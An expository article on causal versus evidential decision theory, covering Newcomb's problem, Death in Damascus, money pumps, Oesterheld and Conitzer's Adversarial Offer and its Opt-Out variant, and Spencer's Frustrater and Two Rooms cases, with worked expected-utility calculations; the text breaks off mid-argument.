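# Money pumps and adversarial offers against causal decision theorists

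## Predictors, causal expected utility and evidential expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what an act would cause, so it gives facts the act cannot affect the same probabilities whichever act is being evaluated. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the act, so an act can have high expected utility because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause that outcome.

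In ordinary life the two rules nearly always recommend the same choice. They can recommend different choices when somebody has predicted what the chooser will do, and a predictor can profit from this by making offers that a follower of CDT will accept and lose money on, on average or even with certainty. Such offers are used to argue against CDT, which is the prevailing theory among people who distinguish the two rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on the cases where the rules disagree.

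### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

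| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given the choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets it at 99%, a common figure. So about 99 of every hundred people who take one box find the million, and about 99 of every hundred who take both find the opaque box empty. We also assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount.

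A follower of EDT would use the calculation given in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

A follower of CDT instead uses the same credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the opaque box is full for both options, because taking a box does not fill or empty it. If this credence is c, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000, which simplifies to c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. With c at 0.5, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. An agent who already expects to take both boxes should have c at about 0.01, which gives $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is always worth exactly $1,000 more, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

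The same problem can arise without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who reason in the same way and choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four payoffs in the table above, with the twin's choice replacing the contents of the box. The twin's choice matches the agent's about as reliably as a prediction would, and the agent has just as little influence over it.

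### The U-value and the V-value

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the two quantities their letters in 1978: U for an act's expected utility in the causal sense, V for its value as news. The neatest way of writing them uses what the philosopher David Lewis named dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. With C for credence and A for an act:

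U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K)

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(A and K)

Both sums run over all the hypotheses K, and V(A and K) is the value of performing A if K is true. The sums differ only in their weights, which are the agent's unconditional credence in K for the U-value and the agent's credence in K conditional on A for the V-value. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", and each determines what either choice would pay.

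Subtracting one line from the other gives

U(A) − V(A) = Σ [C(K) − C(K | A)] × V(A and K)

If performing A is no evidence about which K is true, every bracket is zero and the two values are equal. And the act cannot *cause* one K to be true in place of another, because each K already specifies what every available act would lead to. So a gap can open only when the act is evidence about something that it does not cause. (Evidence of that kind does not guarantee a gap, since the terms can cancel.)

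An act's real effects never create a gap between its causal and evidential expected utility. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam, with numbers from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If she studies, passing is worth 1 and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The evidential expected utility is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. To calculate the causal expected utility, suppose that she gives 20% to "I would pass either way", 70% to "I would pass only if I studied" and 10% to "I would fail either way". The totals are again 0.1 and −0.6. Studying is correlated with passing because it helps her pass, and both calculations include that effect.

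In another of the textbook's examples, the correlation comes from a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. The V-value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining −2, so a follower of EDT abstains. The U-value of smoking is 1 higher than that of abstaining whatever the agent believes about its genes, so a follower of CDT smokes. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing side with CDT here, because abstaining seems only to hide bad news. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", on which a smoker who notices the craving already has the evidence about the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it.

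*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses causal diagrams to contrast EDT and CDT. On its account, an EDT agent conditions on the act as it would on any other observation. A CDT agent treats the act as an outside intervention, which cuts the link between the act and the disposition that the predictor read. This may be the easiest way to see why prediction matters so much to the dispute. The CDT agent evaluates each option as if nothing had caused it, while the predictor bases its prediction on what causes the agent's choice.

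### Causal dominance

The standard argument for two-boxing doesn't use probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty, and the agent's choice has no influence over which. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty, so the agent should two-box. This argument relies on causal dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option if some alternative has a better outcome under every hypothesis about the things the agent cannot affect.

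Without the restriction to things the agent cannot affect, the student could reason that she will either pass or fail, that fun is better than no fun in both cases, and that she should therefore never study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes.

Anyone who maximises U obeys causal dominance. If V(A and K) is greater than V(B and K) for every K, then U(A) is greater than U(B), because U weights both by the same credences C(K). Maximising V does not guarantee this, because the weights for A and for B can differ.

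*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also gives a more vivid version of the argument, in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent already knows this, and it seems odd to act against the advice of a better-informed friend. Stalnaker (1980), in a 1972 letter to Lewis, put the point in terms of betting, saying that the agent could have changed the fair odds on the million by choosing differently, but not the facts. One-boxers answer that people who reason like this nearly always get $1,000.

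Some two-boxers don't rely on causal dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue from counterexamples that the principle is false, and they defend two-boxing on the ground that it maximises actual value. So refuting causal dominance would not defeat every argument for two-boxing.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has a causal expected utility $1,000 higher than one-boxing, however likely the agent thinks it is that the box is full. In other problems, which option has the higher causal expected utility can change as the agent's beliefs about the prediction change. The classic example is Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment was always for Aleppo.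 In the decision problem, the man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death's appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, names one of the two cities. The man dies if he is in that city tomorrow, and otherwise he lives.

Suppose survival is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the predictions are 90% accurate. Let a be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. The U-value of going to Aleppo is 100 × (1 − a), and the U-value of staying in Damascus is 100 × a. Neither city dominates the other, so which has the higher U-value depends on a, and a depends on what the man thinks he is about to do.

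| The man's state of mind | Credence that the book names Aleppo | U-value of Aleppo | U-value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure he will go to Aleppo | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| Evenly divided | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Sure he will stay in Damascus | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |

If he settles on Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 80, but if he switches to Damascus, Aleppo looks better. This is called decision instability, in which deciding on an option is evidence that another option would have been better. For a follower of EDT, each city has a V-value of 10 because he will probably die whichever he chooses, so he has no reason to leave home.

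Instability can also arise in asymmetric choices about money, as in an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* where the agent takes exactly one of three boxes. The transparent box always holds £100. If the predictor foresaw the red box, red holds £120 and green £130. If it foresaw green, red holds £90 and green £70. If it foresaw the transparent box, all three hold £100. An agent who finds the three predictions equally likely gives red a U-value of about £103 and the others £100 each. But if the agent becomes confident that it will take red, green looks better by £10, and if it becomes confident that it will take green, the transparent box looks best. Only an agent confident of taking the transparent box has no better option. Yet with a near-perfect predictor, people who take red get nearly £120 on average.

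Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. This includes the predictor's model of the agent, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

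Philosophers used hypothetical losses to test theories of rationality long before anyone used them against CDT. A money pump, strictly speaking, is a series of trades that returns an agent to its starting point with less money. The agent usually has cyclic preferences. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, they swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to swap B for A, which leaves them with A again but less money.

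A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out. The fault usually lies in the agent's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, and so spends $1.02 on a pair of bets that must pay exactly $1. Both bets can be made at the same time. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets are made at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example with three bets, the last of which must come after the other two, where the agent loses two cents in every case.

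Writers on CDT often use "money pump" more loosely, for any repeatable scheme that extracts money from an agent. This sense suits the subject better because U-values put the options in a consistent order at any given moment, so a seller has no cycle of preferences to exploit. The seller instead exploits the difference between what the agent believes before it chooses and what the choice itself reveals. The essay *Money pumping* distinguishes strong pumps, which restore the agent's exact starting position so the exploiter can begin again, from weak ones, which only return the agent to where it would have been had it never traded.

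In both kinds of argument, the agent should know in advance what offers are coming, since anyone can lose money to offers they didn't expect. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* adds that the exploiter must have no information that the agent lacks. A seller who has predicted the buyer seems to break this condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, solve this by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, which the seller passes on without looking inside. The seller then knows no more about the contents than the buyer does.

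The number of choices in a scheme also matters. If the predictor is fallible and the agent makes a single purchase whose payoff depends on the prediction, the agent will sometimes get lucky, so the seller can count on at most an expected loss for the agent, meaning a loss on average over the possible outcomes. A sure loss, which occurs in every possible outcome, requires either a perfect predictor or a more elaborate scheme, such as a sequence of offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard sure losses as arguably more persuasive, because the parties to this dispute disagree about what an "expectation" is. But a sequence gives the defender of CDT another reply. On a common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article sets out, an agent controls only its current choice, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational when it is made. Someone who holds that view can admit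 that the whole sequence loses money and still deny that any of the agent's choices was a mistake.

Newcomb's problem is neither a money pump nor a Dutch book. The two-boxer misses out on $1 million but leaves with at least $1,000 more than they brought. Charging admission does not help the seller much because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a follower of CDT who realises that the opaque box will be empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. To take money from such a person, a seller needs an offer that they accept even though they could decline and lose nothing.

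## The Adversarial Offer: a single purchase with an expected loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed an offer of this kind, which they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and asks $1 for either. The buyer may purchase one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted that he would buy one of the boxes, only the other contains money. If she predicted that he would buy neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her accuracy is 0.75.

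The buyer knows these rules. He is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about how much money he can expect on average, and he has no coin or other randomising device that the seller can't predict. Buyers who do have one raise separate problems. His profit depends on his choice and her prediction as follows.

| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
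| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys B1, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted this and left B1 empty. There is a 0.25 probability that she predicted one of the other two options and put $3 in B1. The box therefore contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, and she keeps whatever is in the other box, so she gains an average of $0.25 per sale. The same calculation applies to B2. A follower of EDT assigns each purchase a V-value of −$0.25 and walks away, which has a V-value of $0.

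### Why a follower of CDT buys a box

To calculate a U-value, the buyer needs his credences about the seller's prediction, which he can no longer affect. Let p1 be his credence that she predicted B1, p2 his credence that she predicted B2, and p0 his credence that she predicted no purchase. These credences sum to 1.

B1 is empty only if she predicted B1, so his credence that it is full is 1 − p1. Likewise, his credence that B2 is full is 1 − p2. Adding the two gives

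(1 − p1) + (1 − p2) = 2 − (p1 + p2) = 1 + p0

Since p0 can't be negative, the total is at least 1, so the buyer must give at least one of the boxes a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. That box has expected contents of at least $1.50, so buying it for $1 has a U-value of at least $0.50. Walking away has a U-value of $0, so under CDT he should buy.

The seller never leaves both boxes empty, so together they always hold at least $3, and at least one box must be worth $1.50 or more on average.

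The buyer's credences only have to add up to 1 for the proof to work. They don't have to be accurate or agree with the seller's. It also doesn't matter which mistakes the seller tends to make. The U-value of the better box has a minimum of $0.50, which it reaches only if the buyer is certain that the seller predicted a purchase and thinks each box equally likely to be the one predicted.

Take a buyer who thinks it 60% likely that he will end up buying B1, 28% likely that he will buy B2 and 12% likely that he will buy nothing. Suppose also that when the seller is wrong, each of the two wrong predictions is equally likely, with probability 0.125. His credence that she predicted B1 should then be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.125 + 0.12 × 0.125 = 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.30 for B2 and 0.20 for no purchase. The U-values are:

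- Buy B1: 0.50 × $3 − $1 = $0.50
- Buy B2: 0.70 × $3 − $1 = $1.10
- Buy nothing: $0

He buys B2, partly because he had thought himself more likely to buy B1.

Once he has paid, the buyer updates on which box he bought. His credence that the seller predicted B2 rises from 0.30 to 0.75, and his credence that B2 is full falls from 0.70 to 0.25. His valuation of its contents therefore drops from $2.10 to $0.75, which is the seller's own estimate, and he agrees with her that he has overpaid by $0.25. His credence that B1 is full has risen to 0.875. His only new evidence is his own purchase, and he knew beforehand that buying either box would lead him to think he had overpaid for it. As Oesterheld and Conitzer put it, CDT "knows that it will regret its choice".

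### Why the buyer doesn't just multiply $3 by 0.25

Many people object that no sensible causal decision theorist would buy a box, because he can work out that the purchase loses money on average. The box he buys will contain $3 only a quarter of the time, so its expected value is $0.75, less than the $1 price.

He can, but the answer is a V-value, because 0.25 is the probability that a box is full *given that he buys it*. Causal theorists say explicitly that this is the wrong probability to use. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends two-boxing and quotes Lewis's statement that it is "essential" to define utility with unconditional credences. If a causal theorist may use the conditional probability here, it is hard to see why he may not use it in Newcomb's problem, where the same method favours taking one box.

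Could the buyer's unconditional credence in each box being full also be 0.25? For one of them it could. For both it couldn't, because the two credences would then add up to 0.5, and he knows that the seller always fills at least one box. A buyer who is certain that he will take B1 does give B1 a U-value of −$0.25. But he then finds B2 very attractive, as the first row of this table shows. (The table again assumes that the seller's two possible mistakes are equally likely, and amounts are rounded to the cent.)

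| The buyer's state of mind | U-value of B1 | U-value of B2 | U-value of buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure he will buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Sure he will buy B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Sure he will buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Evenly divided between the boxes | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0 |

Buying nothing never has the highest U-value. The third row poses the biggest problem for the objection. A buyer who has firmly decided to refuse will think the seller probably predicted this and filled both boxes, so each looks like a bargain at $1. By CDT's standards, refusing is therefore as unstable as buying either box.

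Neal also notices that the buyer would immediately regret any of the three choices, but he takes this as a reason to doubt the example. He argues that in a related two-stage problem, a follower of CDT who kept changing his mind would choose more or less at random, so a rule against randomising effectively forbids using CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

Schwarz, himself a causal theorist, raises a better objection in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He points out that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options with the credences the buyer had before he began deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which the chosen option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice. By that standard the buyer can't rationally take either box, because once he is about to take one, the other looks better. Schwarz says he sees no appeal in the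 idea that buying is right.

His version of CDT, however, tells the buyer to stay undecided rather than refuse, provided the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end. If she can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but he also has some sympathy for the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. So the objection somewhat weakens the claim that every causal theorist must buy, but it doesn't give causal theorists the simple reason to refuse that the 0.25 sum seemed to offer.

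### What is new compared with Newcomb's problem

One-boxers end up richer, but that has not settled the debate over Newcomb's problem. One influential reply, which Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, is that CDT makes the best of the agent's situation. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 faced an empty opaque box and would have left with nothing if they had taken only that box.

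Oesterheld and Conitzer also accept that a good decision theory can't be expected to earn the most money in every possible problem, because for any theory, somebody can invent a problem that pays people for following a different one. They therefore look for voluntary losses, which they consider worse than missed opportunities. An agent loses money voluntarily if it could have walked away and lost nothing. A prize for following some other theory doesn't produce a voluntary loss, because the agent who misses the prize hasn't paid for anything.

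The Adversarial Offer meets this criterion, because the buyer could have kept his dollar whatever the seller predicted. Joyce's reply also fits the case badly. The two-boxer had no better option given what was in the boxes, but three times out of four the buyer loses $1 on an empty box when both of his other options would have been better. With the same contents, refusing would have saved him the dollar, and buying the other box would have earned him $2.

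Causal theorists can answer that refusing doesn't make the best of the situation either. Three times out of four, the seller has foreseen the refusal, and the person who refuses passes up two boxes that each offer $3 for $1. That is true, and if we judge people by what they could have gained with the contents held fixed, almost everyone does badly here. But the person who refuses has only missed a profit, whereas the buyer has parted with money he already had. Whether that difference matters as much as Oesterheld and Conitzer think depends on what we take a loss to show, and a strict causal theorist may well say that a forgone $2 and a lost $2 are equally bad.

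The offer also tests a different part of CDT from Newcomb's problem. Causal dominance alone justifies two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but in the Adversarial Offer no option is better than another under every prediction. For example, buying B1 does worse than refusing if the seller predicted B1 and better if she didn't. Someone could therefore refuse both boxes in the Adversarial Offer and take both in Newcomb's problem without violating causal dominance. The buyer's expected loss comes from going beyond causal dominance and maximising U.

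A similar instability appears in Death in Damascus, but the man there has no safe third option, and nobody makes money from his choice. The Frustrater, a case by Spencer and Wells, is closer in structure to the Adversarial Offer, though it isn't designed to cost the agent money either.

Nobody is likely to face Newcomb's problem, so a person could believe that one-boxing is rational and still follow CDT in daily life because the expected cost is negligible. That position is harder to defend if other people can make money by creating such problems. The seller has a reason to do so whether she follows CDT or EDT, since she gains $0.25 per sale on average either way. She can also profit with an accuracy below 0.75 if she adjusts the amount she puts in the boxes.

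Such a seller could do without the boxes. Suppose somebody offers to play rock-paper-scissors for money. You get $6 if you win, pay $5 if you lose, and pay nothing for a draw. You may also decline to play. You know from experience that you lose 40% of games against this opponent and win 30%. Suppose these rates hold whichever throw you choose. A game then costs you 0.4 × $5 − 0.3 × $6 = $0.20 on average.

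Now let r, p and s be your credences that the opponent is about to throw rock, paper or scissors, and assume that your own throw can't influence theirs. The U-values are:

- Throw rock: 6s − 5p
- Throw paper: 6r − 5s
- Throw scissors: 6p − 5r

These add up to r + p + s = 1, so at least one throw has a U-value of about $0.33 or more, and CDT recommends playing. The opponent only needs to be modestly good at guessing people's throws, which makes this version much easier to imagine than the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who puts a million dollars in a box.

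### Playing again after losing

If the seller returns every day with two new boxes and a new prediction, then after a hundred purchases the buyer can expect to have lost $1 about 75 times and made $2 about 25 times, for a net loss of $25. It seems that by then he should have learned that buying a box loses money on average.

He has evidence that the seller predicts him correctly about three quarters of the time, but he already believed that before the first round and bought anyway. The U-value depends only on his credences about what she predicted, not on how well her predictions match his choices. His record can change these credences. If the seller has mostly predicted B1, he may raise p1 and buy B2 next time. But p0, p1 and p2 will still add up to 1, so however many rounds he has played, one box will still have a U-value of at least $0.50, which is enough to make him buy.

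A buyer who valued the next box by how his previous purchases had turned out would soon stop buying. About a quarter of those boxes were full, so he would value the next one at $0.75 and refuse to pay $1 for it. He would be using his record to estimate the probability that a box is full given that he buys it, which is the probability that EDT uses.

Stuart Armstrong described a nearly identical problem on an online forum, with the repetition built into the rules. A player faces a predictor called Omega and can say "zero", say "one" or leave. If the player names a number and Omega predicted it, the player loses 1 unit of utility and the game repeats. If Omega predicted wrongly, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. Leaving ends the game with no further loss.

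A follower of CDT will always think that at least one of the two numbers is at least 50% likely to differ from Omega's prediction. Naming that number therefore seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit, which is better than leaving. If Omega is perfect, the player continues forever and loses a unit every round. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the player loses 99 rounds on average before the win that ends the game, for an average total of −96 units. (At 75% accuracy, the player would break even on average, losing three rounds before winning 3 units.) Armstrong expected followers of EDT or FDT to leave after a few tries.

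He concluded that the CDT agent can never learn that Omega predicts *it* well, although it can easily believe that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly. This may be slightly too strong, because CDT allows the agent to believe that Omega predicts it well. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer believes this about the seller, but the belief doesn't enter the calculation in a way that could make leaving look best.

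Theories of learning face a related problem. One common standard, Hannan-consistency, roughly requires that in the long run a learner earns, on average, at least as much as it would have earned by always choosing the best single option. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a simplified Adversarial Offer to show that no learner can guarantee this in its setting, where the environment may depend on predictions of the learner.

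To see why, suppose the seller of the original boxes is a perfect predictor, and compare what people earned with what they would have earned from the same boxes by always buying B1 or always buying B2. Someone who refuses every day earns nothing, but always buying B1 would have earned $2 a day because both boxes were full. Someone who alternates between B1 and B2 loses $1 a day, while always buying B1 would have earned an average of $0.50 a day. The first person falls short by $2 a day and the second by $1.50. Like CDT, this standard evaluates other choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed, so it ranks the person who loses $1 every day above the person who never loses anything.

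## Paying in advance to avoid one's own later choice

Buying a box in the Adversarial Offer loses money only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a problem in which the same buyer is certain to lose money, even though the seller still predicts correctly only 75% of the time. This problem, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, gives the buyer an extra choice the day before the offer.

### The Opt-Out case

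The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Tuesday she will offer the buyer the two boxes at $1 each, under the same rules as before. On Monday she tells him that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay this fee, so his answer is no evidence about what is in the boxes. The buyer knows the whole schedule, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

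He could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But if he follows CDT, he pays the $0.20, because he knows he will still follow CDT on Tuesday. He can foresee that if he leaves Tuesday's offer open, he will buy one of the boxes, though he may not know which. Whichever he buys, he will lose an average of $0.25, so he expects to do better by paying $0.20 to cancel the offer than by leaving it open.

A causal theorist cannot use this average to value a box on Tuesday, because the average is conditional on his buying the box. He can use it on Monday, when he is only choosing whether to pay the fee and Tuesday's purchase is something he expects to happen if he doesn't pay.

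The U-value formula gives the same answer. Suppose the buyer thinks that he is equally likely to end up with B1 or B2, and that the seller is equally likely to make either of her two possible mistakes. He then has the following credences about her prediction.

| Seller predicted | Buyer's credence | Probability that he will buy the empty box | Average result of leaving the offer open |
|---|---|---|---|
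| B1 | 0.4375 | 6/7 | −$0.57 |
| B2 | 0.4375 | 6/7 | −$0.57 |
| No purchase | 0.125 | 0 | +$2.00 |

Weighting the last column by the credences gives −$0.25. The weights are unconditional, as CDT requires. The third column reflects the link between the prediction and the buyer's choice, because if the seller predicted B1, the buyer will probably buy B1.

On Tuesday he has the same credences about the prediction, but buying a box is now one of his options, and for a buyer evenly divided between the boxes, each has a U-value of about $0.69. So on Monday he expects a purchase to lose $0.25, and on Tuesday he expects it to gain about $0.69, although he has learned nothing about the boxes in between. *Frustration and Delay*, a paper on a related problem, quotes the causal theorist James Joyce as saying that CDT "assesses future acts using their current news values". CDT therefore uses V-values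 for the agent's future choices and U-values for its present one.

The fee is less than the $0.25 the seller would make on average from selling a box, so she should prefer that the buyer decline Monday's offer. If he accepts, he loses less than he would lose on average on Tuesday, but the loss is certain.

### Why the fault lies in Tuesday's rule

Paying on Monday is sensible for someone who is going to buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. A buyer who followed CDT on Monday and EDT on Tuesday would expect to refuse the boxes, so he would value the open offer at $0 and keep his twenty cents. Schwarz denies that CDT tells the buyer to take a box on Tuesday, but he also finds it acceptable for a buyer to pay if he knows that he is inclined to take one.

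In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, and both follow CDT. She pays the $0.20 to keep her husband away from the boxes. She is hard to criticise, since she can't control what he will do and is right about what it will cost them. A buyer who makes Monday's decision himself is in the same position with respect to his own later choice.

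A causal theorist might reply that there is nothing wrong with judging a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT would pay to commit themselves to one-boxing before the predictor examined them, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. After the examination, they would take both boxes. Followers of EDT make a similar reversal when both boxes are transparent. They would pay beforehand to commit to one-boxing, but would take both boxes after seeing their contents.

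Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these reversals aren't strong arguments against either theory. In each case, something that happens between the two decisions explains the change. The CDT follower can no longer affect the box's contents, and the EDT follower sees them, so a commitment is no longer evidence about them. But in the Opt-Out case, the seller makes her prediction before both decisions, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his valuation only because a future choice has become a present one.

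### Charging for a reversal

The seller could instead wait until the buyer has bought a box and then charge him to undo the purchase, which might seem simpler. By then the buyer values the box at $0.75, so he would accept a refund of his dollar minus a fee of, say, ten cents. The seller would make ten cents whatever the boxes contained.

This scheme fails if the buyer knows the reversal is coming. He can see that if he buys a box, he will end up paying ten cents to return it, so he may decide not to buy one. Keeping the reversal secret wouldn't help, because the buyer is supposed to know what offers are coming. A known right of return would protect him from the Adversarial Offer. The opt-out works because it comes before the purchase, so a buyer who looks ahead has a reason to pay for it.

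A reversal fee can work if the agent cannot decline at the start. Schwarz discusses an example by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which an agent must take box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box contains nothing, the next one contains $100, and the third contains a bill for $100.

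Suppose the agent has taken A, and let x be its credence that it will keep A. The U-value of keeping A is 100x − 100, and the U-value of swapping it for B is 100x − 60. Swapping is $40 better for any x, so a CDT agent will pay to swap, whichever box it took first. If the predictor is infallible, the agent ends up with an empty box and a $60 loss. An EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even. Foreseeing the swap doesn't help the CDT agent, because it will face the same choice whichever box it starts with.

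### The Frustrater and Two Rooms

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes another agent who gives up money to avoid her own later choice, but here no seller profits. He starts with the Frustrater, a case from his earlier work with Wells. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor, also called the Frustrater, put all $100 in one box if it predicted that she would take the other, and $50 in each if it predicted that she would take the envelope.

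| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Let a, b and e be the agent's credences that the Frustrater predicted A, B and the envelope. Then, in dollars:

U(A) = 100b + 50e

U(B) = 100a + 50e

U(A) + U(B) = 100(a + b + e) = 100

The U-values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has a U-value of $50 or more. The envelope has a U-value of $40. CDT therefore always recommends taking a box, although people who take a box usually find nothing in it.

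Spencer then adds an earlier choice and calls the result Two Rooms. In Room 1, the agent receives $35. In Room 2, she faces the Frustrater, which predicted yesterday what she would take if she went in. If she follows CDT and knows that she always will, she is certain that she would take a box in Room 2. If the Frustrater is an almost perfect predictor, that box will almost certainly be empty, so entering Room 2 has a U-value of about $0 and she chooses the $35.

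The predictor doesn't have to be nearly that good. In Spencer's other example, the agent's credence is 0.4 that all the money is in A, 0.4 that it is all in B, and 0.2 that each box contains $50. If all the money is in one box, there is a 0.2 probability that she will take that box. The U-value of entering Room 2 is

0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

She still prefers the $35, although this Frustrater is right only 64% of the time. Once inside Room 2, with the same credences, she would assign each box a U-value of 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $50 and prefer either to the envelope. So she takes $35 in Room 1 when she could have entered Room 2 and taken $40 for certain.

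### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer's argument relies on a principle about which decisions a rational agent would prefer to face. He doesn't think that missing out on the extra $5 proves the agent is irrational, because he believes that rational agents can sometimes lose money over a series of choices.

Spencer says that a decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would pay that sum, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would pay it. Room 2 guarantees $40 because it contains the envelope. Room 1 forces $35. According to the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. He assumes here that the agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't forget anything or change what she wants.

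He derives the principle from the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. Suppose a third room contains only the $40 envelope. The agent should strictly prefer this room to Room 1, because $40 is more than $35. Room 2 has the same envelope plus two boxes that she can ignore, so she should like it at least as much as the third room. If her preferences are transitive, she must strictly prefer Room 2 to Room 1.

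The principle applies only to agents who expect to choose rationally. Spencer gives the example of a man with a brain lesion that will make him pick the worst available option. If one option is terrible, he should instead go to a room where he gets a smaller sum and has no choice to make. An agent who fully expects to choose one of the best options doesn't have this reason to avoid a choice.

Spencer says that an agent *embodies* a decision theory if she knows that she always chooses an option it recommends. His argument has two premises:

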